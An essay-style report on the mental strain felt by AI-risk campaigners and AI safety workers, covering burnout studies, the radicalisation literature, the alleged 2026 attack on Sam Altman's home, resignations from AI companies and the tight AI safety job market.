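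The public probably takes climate activists' fears more seriously than AI campaigners' fears. Among the Bristol participants, 88% were somewhat or very concerned about climate change, and most of the British controls shared the activists' values and admired them, though some said that other people thought activists were crazy. A climate activist's friends may dislike the way they protest but still agree that the problem is real. In the Seismic Foundation's research, the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so an AI campaigner's friends may find the fear itself strange. Joining a campaign group could therefore be more of a relief for AI campaigners, because it may be the only place where they don't have to defend being afraid. They could also come to depend on the group more than is good for them, since leaving would mean losing the only people who understand.

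The largest difference between fear of climate change and fear of AI may be how soon people expect the danger to arrive. The most distressed students in the American survey focused more than the others on the speed of climate change, and one was frightened by a clock in New York that counts down the time left. Many of them were thinking about the next few decades, while some people who fear AI expect to die within five years.

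If AI campaigners followed the British pattern, with more fear at six months and less interference with daily life at twelve, someone with that expectation could spend up to a fifth of the time they think they have left waiting for relief, and they might not wait that long. A short deadline makes it harder to justify an evening off, and alarming news about AI can arrive before a campaigner has got used to the last alarming news. AI campaigners may not get a year like the one the British activists had, in which their distress could rise and settle while the danger changed fairly slowly.

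## Burnout and escalation among activists

Some of the people who dropped out of the year-long British study may have been too exhausted to continue. Two teams, one in Austria and one in England, have recently asked activists directly about exhaustion.

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by prolonged strain in work or activism. The three dimensions come from the psychologist Christina Maslach. Psychologists first described burnout in people whose jobs involve helping others, such as doctors, teachers and social workers. Detachment often takes the form of cynicism, as when an organiser who used to learn every newcomer's name begins to find newcomers irritating. An organiser who has lost effectiveness may get less done, or may feel that the work doesn't matter despite still getting plenty done.

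Researchers who study activists often define burnout by behavior. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, describe it as the point at which accumulated stress from activism forces someone to cut back or stop, at least for a while. They held interviews of about 50 minutes with each of five people who had reached that point. All five were in their twenties or early thirties and had been deeply involved in the climate movement. Between them, they had worked full-time hours without pay, lived in protest camps and been arrested repeatedly.

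*Burnout among disability activists in England* (Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 disabled people who campaign, give advice or work on policy in the disability movement. It used the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that measures exhaustion and disengagement (roughly what Maslach calls cynicism). The scores were based on only half of the 16 questions, because the full set didn't measure the two things consistently in this group. On scales from 0 to 100, the activists averaged 74 for exhaustion but only 49 for disengagement.

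The English activists were worn out, but most had not turned against the work. Adwan-Kamara and colleagues think this is partly because disabled people can't escape a benefits system that shapes their lives. People who fear extinction can't escape AI either, so AI campaigners might also keep going long after they are exhausted, though that is only an inference.

The exhaustion score may partly reflect respondents' health. More than 40% of them had a condition that limits their energy, and this group scored about 12 points higher than the rest. One question was whether people usually felt worn out and weary after work, and many people with such a condition might have said yes even if they had never gone to a protest.

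### Burnout, depression and tiredness

Depression usually affects a person's whole life. A depressed campaigner may stop enjoying music and supper with friends as well as meetings, while a burnt-out one may dread meetings but still enjoy a weekend away. In practice the two can overlap. Lilly, one of the Austrians (all five chose pseudonyms), had always enjoyed organising but came to find it only a strain, which sounds like burnout. Rose said that when things went badly she thought she was bad and everything was bad, which sounds closer to depression. Someone who has felt low about everything for weeks should see a doctor, because a break from campaigning may not be enough.

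Ordinary tiredness goes away with rest, but burnout can return quickly. Beppo, another of the Austrians, came home from a relaxing holiday with more energy. One full day of meetings and emails exhausted him again, and the next day he decided to stop.

But Beppo's case also shows that burnout can be hard to separate from a reasoned decision to leave. He had come to doubt that confrontational protest was right for him. He compared conviction and stress to weights on a scale, and said he couldn't bear the pressure once he no longer believed in the work. One way to tell the difference is to ask what the person would want after a long rest. Someone who would gladly go back was tired. Someone who still believes in the campaign but can't face it is probably burnt out, and someone who feels fine but still thinks the tactics are wrong has made a reasoned decision to leave.

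Campaign groups have a reason to ask, because a group that puts every departure down to burnout will miss criticism of its methods.

### How many activists burn out

People often repeat that half or more of activists burn out, and Lord and colleagues give the figure as 50–60% of activists within social movements. They take it from earlier literature and don't say who was in the sample, how long anyone was followed, or what counted as burnout. Without those details, a group can't use the estimate to predict how many volunteers it will lose.

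This figure is also easy to confuse with one that Lord and colleagues mention from research on student activists, 60% of whom said that activism had harmed their psychological wellbeing. A student could report that harm after one bad term without ever coming close to quitting.

In the English survey, 11% of respondents said they were not at all burnt out, 54.5% somewhat, 22.4% very and 12% extremely. The burnout rate in this group is therefore 89%, 34% or 12%, depending on which answers count as burnout. None of these is a rate for activists in general. Adwan-Kamara and colleagues point out that people may have answered because they were burnt out and wanted to say so, or because they were well enough to spare the time. The team also had to discard most of the 945 completed questionnaires it received, many of which came from bots.

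Surveys of current activists also underestimate burnout because they miss people who have left. Imagine that 100 people join a campaign, 50 of them burn out, and 40 of those 50 leave for good. A researcher who surveys the remaining 60 will find that 10 have burnt out, or about 17%, when the true figure is 50%. Advertising for people who have suffered from burnout leads to an overestimate instead. Lord and colleagues recruited only people who had burnt out, so all five of the Austrians had.

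Following everyone who joins a group, including those who leave, would give a better estimate of the burnout rate, but no one seems to have done this for AI campaigners. It is reasonable for a volunteer coordinator to expect some burnout, but not to quote a percentage.

### Causes inside and outside the group

The Austrian activists described guilt as one of the pressures on them. Sunny wanted to be able to say later in life that she had done everything she could, which is an impossible standard. Lilly used to feel guilty about buying a plastic bottle of water, and made her closest friends feel guilty for driving. This strained the friendships that might have given her a rest from the movement.

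In Hazel's group, people partly bragged about how much they worked. Other activists saw that Hazel was doing too much and offered to take over some tasks, but Hazel wouldn't listen, because Hazel defined themselves entirely by what they did. Sunny hid how bad she felt because she was afraid that the others would stop giving her things to do and that they would take on too much themselves. Telling activists like Hazel and Sunny to look after themselves probably won't achieve much while everyone around them admires overwork.

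Nobody in these groups was responsible for telling activists when they had done enough. Rose pointed out that activists set their own tasks and have no maximum hours. Paid staff in AI safety can burn out too, but volunteers have no contract that sets their working hours.

Conflict also wore people down. Beppo went into meetings knowing who would take which side and tried to win individuals over beforehand, but he found the pressure too much. Friendships could be shallower than they seemed, too. Rose saw other activists constantly but didn't know their hobbies, worries or dreams, and she lost touch with them when she stopped going to meetings. She wanted to go back for the company, even though the meetings stressed her.

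Rose's account suggests that activists whose friends are all in the campaign can't take a break from it without being lonely. Hazel took two months off and then returned, partly to see people they liked. Hazel also said that activism was the main reason they came out of burnout, and added with a laugh that this was not very healthy.

Some of the worst setbacks came from outside the movement. A city threatened to sue Hazel and others for millions, and then someone set fire to a wooden hut at a protest camp while people Hazel knew were inside. Nobody was hurt, but Hazel was exhausted for months afterwards. Rose reached her breaking point after an eviction. She had spent a year at a protest camp, seeing the same people every day, and it ended overnight. She concluded she had given up her whole life for nothing.

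Rose reacted very differently from the British road protesters whom Drury and Reicher studied, who lost their land and came away more certain of being right. They still had one another and a campaign to carry on, while Rose lost the place, the people and the plan together. How a defeat affects activists may depend a good deal on whether their group survives it.

In England, about two thirds of those who felt burnt out named their activism as a cause, usually along with their home life or other work. Adwan-Kamara and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the barriers disabled people face, rather than activism itself, cause the burnout. The written comments partly support this, since government policy and austerity were among the most common themes. But the two causes are hard to separate. One respondent was exhausted by mediating between people who needed services and the authorities that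 provided them, which was both a form of activism and a barrier. Younger respondents scored worse on both scales. Those under 35 scored about 18 points higher for exhaustion than those aged 55 or over, perhaps because older activists who burnt out in their thirties had left long ago.

Most AI campaigners don't live in protest camps or rely on the services they are fighting over, so some of these causes will affect few of them. The shortage of people probably matters more to them because their groups are small. Beppo kept working despite his doubts because nobody else could take on his role, and he left once several teammates were doing the job well.

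### The case against constant urgency

All five Austrians described a sense of crisis, and Beppo's account suggests that it can exhaust people who don't feel it strongly themselves. He said the climate made him sad but not pressured, yet he spent a lot of effort calming colleagues who reacted to every problem in a panic.

Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, thinks the pause movement has the same problem. She argues that averting a catastrophe will take many people each doing a small part, and that they may fail through no fault of any one of them. In her view, someone who believes they must fix it alone has misunderstood the situation. She describes an impulse, which she has felt herself, to keep the danger in mind at every moment and refuse to live normally, as if that were a way of fighting it. She says this has no effect on AI, and that when people stop, their allies, mistaking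 panic for seriousness, try to draw them back in.

Elmore thinks panic also ruins strategy. Frightened campaigners want results within weeks, so they switch between short-term plans before any has had time to work. Her own plan takes three to six years, with some benefits along the way. She suspects that some people repeat a three-year forecast to themselves because it means the strain will end, since by then they will have either succeeded or died. Some, she says, are so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying. Anyone who feels that way needs help immediately, whatever they believe about AI.

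She proposes preparing instead for a long war, in which people support one another, enjoy what is good in their lives and contribute steadily.

One objection to pacing oneself is that there may not be time for a long war. If AI is going to kill everyone in two years, a six-year plan is useless, and resting now to work better in year five makes no sense. When a reader asked Elmore whether nobody should work on the shortest timelines, she asked whether the people who say they are doing so are really working or just panicking. She added that if nothing could succeed within three years, people should spend their time on things that take longer.

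She is right about that case, but her argument leaves out the case in which some quick work would help. Suppose a volunteer can do one unit of useful work a month indefinitely, or one and a half units a month for a year before burning out. The table uses invented figures to show the total work done before the deadline.

| Time left | Steady pace | Sprint, then quit for good | Sprint, a year off, then steady pace |
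|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 18 months | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 36 months | 36 | 18 | 30 |

Nobody knows which row applies. If *p* is the chance that only 12 months remain, and otherwise 36 months remain, the volunteer who sprints and comes back after a year off should expect to do more than the steady one when

18*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 12*p* + 36(1 − *p*),

which works out as *p* > 0.5. For a volunteer who would never come back, *p* has to be above 0.75. A person can believe that there is a serious chance of catastrophe within a year and still do more good by pacing themselves.

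The table favors sprinting because it is based on the assumption that sprinters choose their work as well as anyone else. If panic leads people to spend their evenings on posts that achieve nothing, as Elmore thinks it often does, sprinting is the worse choice in every row. On the other hand, the table gives every month equal weight, although a month's work just before a legislature votes may be worth a year's work afterwards.

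Sprints make most sense before a fixed deadline. Volunteers who know that a vote is three weeks away can work every evening and then stop, but forecasts of extinction don't give them a date on which to stop. If extinction hasn't happened after three years, the forecast will probably have moved, and exhausted campaigners will have to begin another sprint.

The evidence for Elmore's view is mostly her own experience of running a group, and she has an interest in the answer because some of her critics want her group to move faster. The Austrian interviews are consistent with her view, but people who had campaigned intensively for two years and felt fine were not eligible to take part.

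### When people turn to radical action

Activists who conclude that ordinary campaigning is too slow might quit or try something more drastic. The psychologist Nicole Tausch and her colleagues examined the second response in three surveys published in 2011. They questioned 332 students about protests against tuition fees in Germany, 156 Indian Muslims about their group's disadvantage, and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy. They distinguished ordinary protest, such as demonstrations, from radical action, which breaks society's rules and can extend to violence.

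People with a stronger sense of collective efficacy were more inclined to ordinary protest and less inclined to radical action. Anger was strongly associated with ordinary protest but more weakly, or not at all, with radical action. Contempt was associated with radical action. Tausch and colleagues explain that angry people may still want to reconcile with the other side, whereas contemptuous people have given up on it. Those who also think nothing else will work may feel they have nothing to lose.

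These were surveys, so they can't establish what caused what, and they are of little use for predicting what any individual will do. Plenty of people think protest is useless, and nearly all of them stay at home. None of the surveys was about AI. If the results do carry over, which is an inference, the people to worry about are those who have lost faith in lawful campaigning and also despise the people who run AI companies, not everyone who is very frightened or very angry.

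Not every dramatic tactic is a sign of lost hope. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic, and other campaigners fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. A hunger striker endangers their own health but doesn't attack anyone, and the tactic works only if the people inside the building, or the public, care what happens to the striker. Someone who felt only contempt for these people would have little reason to try it. Reichstadter also used dramatic tactics before his work on AI, so fear of AI can't fully explain what he does. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

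Both of Stop AI's founders were previously involved in PauseAI. Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to engage in civil disobedience, which her group rejects. They founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested at OpenAI. In early December 2025, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

By then Stop AI had gone through a far more serious split over non-violence. According to Goldman, the other founder reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence during an internal dispute, allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders, and disappeared. In November 2025 callers told police he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been committed to non-violence.

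The threats remain allegations, and nobody has reported what the founder believed about the chances of peaceful protest. It is therefore unclear whether he lost faith in it and turned to violence, as Tausch and colleagues' surveys might suggest. The dispute does show that a group can reject violence and act on that decision, since the remaining members kept to non-violence and the founder left.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

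On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was injured. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to threaten to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Officials say he was carrying a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

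The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* also lists eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accuses prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

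The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* covers the plea hearing in May. Ward blames a mental health crisis and says the accused had publicly argued for peaceful ways of dealing with AI's dangers. The accused's parents also spoke of recent mental health problems. The district attorney calls the attack targeted and says she has the evidence to prove the charges.

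Ward later told reporters that the accused had been in acute psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, at the time and was now receiving treatment. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking it for the time being. He had not been convicted as of 8 July, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

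His known links with campaign groups are slight. PauseAI says he joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous." In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore told Goldman that the server is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that he never had an official role.

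He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he received a firm yes and then stopped posting, several months before the attack. The answer made the group's rule clear but ended the conversation, so the members never found out why he was asking.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI and is PauseAI's largest funder, also condemned it. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

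Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, thinks condemning violence is not enough. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replies that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups seeking regulation or a pause, which are quite different from groups that want to destroy technology by force. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery.

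Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, since a person who thinks everyone is about to die may feel that ordinary limits no longer apply. But people who believe that extinction is likely can hardly be expected to keep it to themselves, and others would still find the belief online if PauseAI closed. Campaigners can, however, control how they talk about it. If the link that Tausch and colleagues found between contempt and radical action holds here, it would be safer to describe the danger without treating AI developers as monsters, and to tell newcomers about campaigns that have achieved something.

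Lubrano's point about the Luddites suggests that peaceful groups might even prevent violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise argues that non-violent organising gives people something other than violence to do. This should work best for people who believe the organising can succeed. Someone in a psychotic crisis needs medical care, and a campaign may make little difference to them, whether it is good or gloomy.

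The attack can't settle any of this. A court hasn't yet decided whether the accused did it, and even if he did, any or all of his fear of AI, the messages he read online and a psychotic illness could have contributed. He is also a poor example of what activism does to distressed people, because his activism amounted to only 34 messages in two years.

Even a clearer case would reveal almost nothing about the risk. If exactly one of 2,000 frightened people who joined a campaign committed an attack, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. To learn whether joining raised or lowered the risk, researchers would also need to know how many equally frightened people stayed away and how many of those turned to violence.

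## Changing career because of fear about AI

Looking for a job in AI safety is a far more common way to go beyond volunteering. As a way of coping, it differs from joining a campaign in several respects, most of which put more at stake for the person.

A job in AI safety is harder to give up than volunteering. A volunteer who finds PauseAI meetings upsetting can stop going and lose only the company. Rose, the Austrian activist, lost touch with her friends when she did this, but she had no salary to lose. A teacher who has left the classroom for an AI safety organisation has to think about AI at work even when it upsets her. Her salary depends on the danger, or at least on funders continuing to believe in it. Her colleagues probably become her friends, and when strangers ask what she does, she has to talk about a catastrophe. If she later decides that the danger was exaggerated, or that the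 work makes her miserable, she has to find a new job and probably new friends at the same time.

The threat can also affect decisions outside work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez tells Greenberg that some people in the field are considering having children later, or not at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers.

But a job also brings money, colleagues and, in principle, fixed hours. A manager can tell an employee that they have done enough, which nobody did for the Austrian volunteers. Someone who has been campaigning every evening after a day of unrelated work might get their evenings back. So a career change could be better or worse for a frightened person than volunteering. It also depends on an employer hiring them, whereas anyone can hand out flyers.

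### Students who left Harvard and MIT

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and dropped out because she feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate," she told Forbes, as Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She expected most of the ways AGI might arrive to lead to human extinction. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

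Fear may not have been her only reason. She had gone to MIT hoping to meet people who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. Her colleagues at her new job do want this, so if she feels better now, being around them could explain it as well as working on the problem could.

According to the blog post *No Fate But What We Make*, Adam Kaufman left Harvard, where he was studying physics and computer science, to work full-time at Redwood Research on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The post groups him with students who fear that AGI will arrive too soon for graduation to matter, but it doesn't quote him, so he may have left because of an interesting job offer rather than fear.

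A student can also leave college without being frightened of AI. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who served in the university's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate someone's career, each year at college takes a year away from the short time they have to work. He expected AGI in perhaps four years and full automation of the economy in five or six.

If AI takes over all paid work in five years, a student who spends two more years finishing a degree will have a career of three years instead of five, a loss of 40%. If the career would otherwise last 40 years, those two years are only 5% of it, and the degree may well be worth the time. The decision therefore depends heavily on a forecast that experts dispute. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years. A student who can take a leave of absence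 doesn't have to decide which forecast is right, because they can try a job and still be able to return to the degree.

### Staff who left AI companies

People who work at AI companies already have jobs connected with the danger, so changing career usually means moving to a different kind of work related to AI risk. Several did so publicly in the autumn of 2026.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September after about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation post, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives." In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Booth's (2026) interview with him for TIME, Coxon said he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control. He said he definitely regretted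 his part in it, and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing has a decent chance of going wrong.

Coxon's decision sounds more like duty than an attempt to feel better, though alarm is obviously part of it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have gained his first shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he was in a better position than most people who quit a job on principle, but he didn't have another job lined up. He hoped to help the public understand what the future with AI might look like, but wasn't sure how.

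Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. He thinks humanity may not survive, but he says he moved because of what METR could achieve. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he wants to show that outsiders can check whether this has happened.

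David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson wanted nuclear-level safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Like Benton, he gave a professional reason for leaving, and someone could agree with it without feeling dread.

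Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI earlier, was more open about his fear. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* quotes him as being "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long. The BGR reporter wondered why someone so worried hadn't stayed to help from inside. Fear of AI can equally be a reason to stay on a safety team or to leave one.

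Neither Coxon nor Benton says whether leaving made him feel better. Public resignations are a poor source on this question because people write them to change what companies and governments do, and losing sleep is a weaker argument for regulation than a company cutting corners. People may therefore overstate duty and understate fear when they give their reasons.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, published an open letter to AI researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, since staff have far more information and resources than the public, but asks them to consider honestly whether they want to take part in an effort that may be pushing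 humanity closer to disaster.

Bengio's letter is an appeal to conscience. It doesn't promise that leaving will relieve anyone's fear, but it does offer hope. He writes that there is a path to AI that remains under human control, and that groups such as his are short of people like his readers, among other things. He has an interest in how they respond because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

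His letter also describes how a job can shape what a person lets themselves believe. He says he long minimised his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. This is close to coping through denial, and a salary and a reputation give people strong reasons to do it. A job in AI safety can bias people the other way, towards believing that the danger is large.

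According to Coxon, the colleagues who stayed agreed that the danger was serious, but had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. Bengio quotes this description as a warning. Yet in the psychology of coping, their response looks fairly healthy, because they accept what they can't control and work on what they can. Whether it is the right response depends on whether they really can't affect the race, and feeling calmer isn't evidence that they can't. If a hundred researchers each think that quitting on their own would change nothing, they may all stay, even if quitting together would have slowed the company down.

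### How people in the field say they feel

The best available figures on strain in this kind of work come from the survey by Greenberg's team, which drew between about 60 and 110 answers to each question and wasn't limited to AI. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had been in the field for less than ten years. Greenberg gives these results in the 80,000 Hours interview:

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
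|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry around the work | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to effectiveness or productivity | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The median respondent ticked six difficulties, but very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Most were still functioning, though they found the work hard and had trouble stopping.

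These percentages would be imprecise even if the respondents had been a random sample of the field. The burnout figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way with 110 answers and about 12 with 60. Greenberg notes that "burnout" can mean a loss of motivation to one person and being too stressed to function to another, so the 59% are not all burnt out in Maslach's sense.

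The respondents weren't a random sample, either. Like the surveys of current activists, this one would mostly have missed people who had left because of the strain, and it would also have missed people who applied for years and never got in.

The survey also lacks a comparison group. Without knowing how many lawyers or nurses of the same age have trouble switching off, nobody can say whether 68% is unusual.

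The most serious gap in the evidence on whether a career change relieves distress is that nobody measured these people's distress before they changed. An accountant frightened of AI might score 14 on an anxiety scale, move to an AI safety organisation, and score 11 a year later. A survey that reached her only after the move would count her as anxious but miss the improvement. A colleague who went from 5 to 11 would look the same. The results are therefore compatible with most people feeling better after the move, and with most feeling worse.

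Greenberg and Rodriguez also discuss how status can keep people working. Greenberg says that people in a community that admires hard work can compete over who works hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it. Rodriguez had told herself that she worked hard purely for impact, but realized she also wants her manager to think well of her. A career change probably makes this worse, since the people whose approval a worker wants may also decide whether to renew their contract. Greenberg compares such workers to athletes who train at full effort every day and get injured. He argues that rest would be the better strategy even for someone who cared only about winning.

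### Getting a place, and then a job

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted between 4% and 7%. One of its directors has said that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers without a better option.

People who get in often move on to another temporary position. About three quarters of MATS fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months, which in 2024 required a grant from an outside funder. Five months after one group of 18 finished their extensions, MATS found that six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributes the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety positions than researchers who want them. A group of 18 is far too small to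 give a reliable rate. Its members were also highly selected, so applicants in general have probably done worse.

MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety, though that can mean a permanent job, a PhD or a four-month grant. Among 647 alumni of nine fairly advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, and 11.1% did another afterwards.

Nobody seems to have properly counted the permanent jobs in AI safety. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in 2025. The true number may be a few thousand, since some people do such work elsewhere. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, plus about 300 places for other kinds of work.

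The first figure counts places over a year and the second counts people at one moment, so they don't show that there are twice as many fellows as jobs. If each fellowship lasts three months, 2,250 places a year keep only about 560 people busy at any time. The figures still imply that there will be too few jobs for people finishing fellowships. On the generous assumption that the field has 3,000 jobs, that a tenth of the people in them leave each year, and that the number of jobs grows by 30% a year, employers need to fill 1,200 posts in a year when up to 2,250 people finish research fellowships. Some of those people will go back to university or take another fellowship, but others will have to compete for jobs with experienced applicants from outside the field.

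Interviews that MATS held with hiring managers and funders in late 2025 suggest that organisations were very selective and mostly wanted senior people who could work with little supervision. The big AI companies largely filled such roles internally. A 24-year-old who enters the field out of fear, with only a short course as training, is not the kind of candidate these employers described.

Low acceptance rates can also make some applicants too pessimistic about their chances. In an older online discussion, one person said that technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research had drawn about 100 applicants for every place. Another replied that the advertisements had hardly any firm requirements, so many people applied without experience that the employers wanted but hadn't listed. An experienced engineer's chance in such a round could therefore be far better than 1%, and a beginner's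 far worse.

### When the applications fail

Suppose someone applies to ten programmes that each accept 5% of applicants. If every application were an independent draw, the chance of ten rejections would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

In practice, selectors look for similar things, so some people do well everywhere and others nowhere. Imagine that 10% of applicants have a 32% chance at each programme and the other 90% have a 2% chance, which still averages 5%. The share of applicants who collect ten rejections is then

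0.10 × 0.68¹⁰ + 0.90 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Being turned down ten times would be the normal result.

On the same invented figures, a person who knows nothing else about themselves has a 10% chance of being one of the strong candidates before applying. This falls to about 7% after one rejection, just under 4% after three and around 0.3% after ten. A single rejection therefore reveals little and is a poor reason to give up, but ten are a good reason to learn a skill, aim at a different kind of role or help in some other way. Most applicants will find it hard to react this calmly, particularly when a rejection comes without an explanation.

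Applying for a new job in order to feel less helpless may well work in the early stages. Choosing a course, finishing a practice project and sending off a form are finite tasks that the applicant controls, like running a stall or handing out flyers as a volunteer. After that, the applicant has to wait, and the success of their plan for coping depends on a hiring committee's decision.

In Lazarus and Folkman's model, people reassess their situation after each attempt to cope with it. A rejected applicant can easily conclude both that the danger is as great as before and that the people working on it don't want their help. Neither conclusion troubles someone who applied mainly because the work looked interesting, since they can take an interesting job elsewhere. A frightened applicant who has spent months reading about extinction to prepare for interviews may end up more frightened than when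 they began.

Applying again is problem-focused coping, which was associated with more distress among the women in Terry and Hynes's study after their fertility treatment failed. The same may be true of rejected AI safety applicants, but this is only an inference, because they can usually do more than those women could to improve their chances, and nobody seems to have followed them to find out how they feel. A programme that rejects more than 90% of its applicants could study this quite cheaply by asking all of them about their mood when they apply and again six months later.

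If an organisation rejects an applicant for somebody more capable, the danger gets slightly better attention than the applicant would have given it. That can be a real comfort to applicants who mainly wanted the work done. Those who needed to do it themselves may do better to look for a role without a gatekeeper, such as in a local campaign group. One commenter, who described thinking about AI safety as "crazymaking" outside the places where the field is concentrated, suggested that people without a job in it set a reminder to contact legislators every month or two, delete Twitter, and otherwise try not to think about it much.

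### Whether the subject or the job causes the strain

People in the field argued over what the results of Greenberg's survey meant. One commenter thought the usual explanation, that people suffer because they are grappling with the end of the world, was partly true but also flattering. The commenter suggested that AI safety might simply be another high-pressure field, with long hours, competition for status, uncertain careers and perfectionists who give up their lives outside work to succeed.

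To support this, the commenter used a chatbot to collect figures on early-career academics. The figures come from Nature's surveys of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, a study of 302 Australian PhD students, a meta-analysis on PhD students' mental health, and a study of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin.

| | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
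| Boundaries around work | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of the Australian students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry around their work | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of the Berlin researchers were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
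| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to work |

The figures in the table aren't closely comparable. Worry about work is much more common than clinically significant anxiety, so comparing 54% with 17% gives almost no indication of which group is more anxious. The last row is the closest match, and the academics look slightly worse off in it even though their question was narrower. It is therefore difficult to argue from these figures that AI safety is unusually hard, though they don't show that it is no harder than academia.

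Another commenter objected that academics have bad pay, no job security and too few posts for the number of PhDs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, something else must be making them unhappy, and the obvious candidate is the subject of their work.

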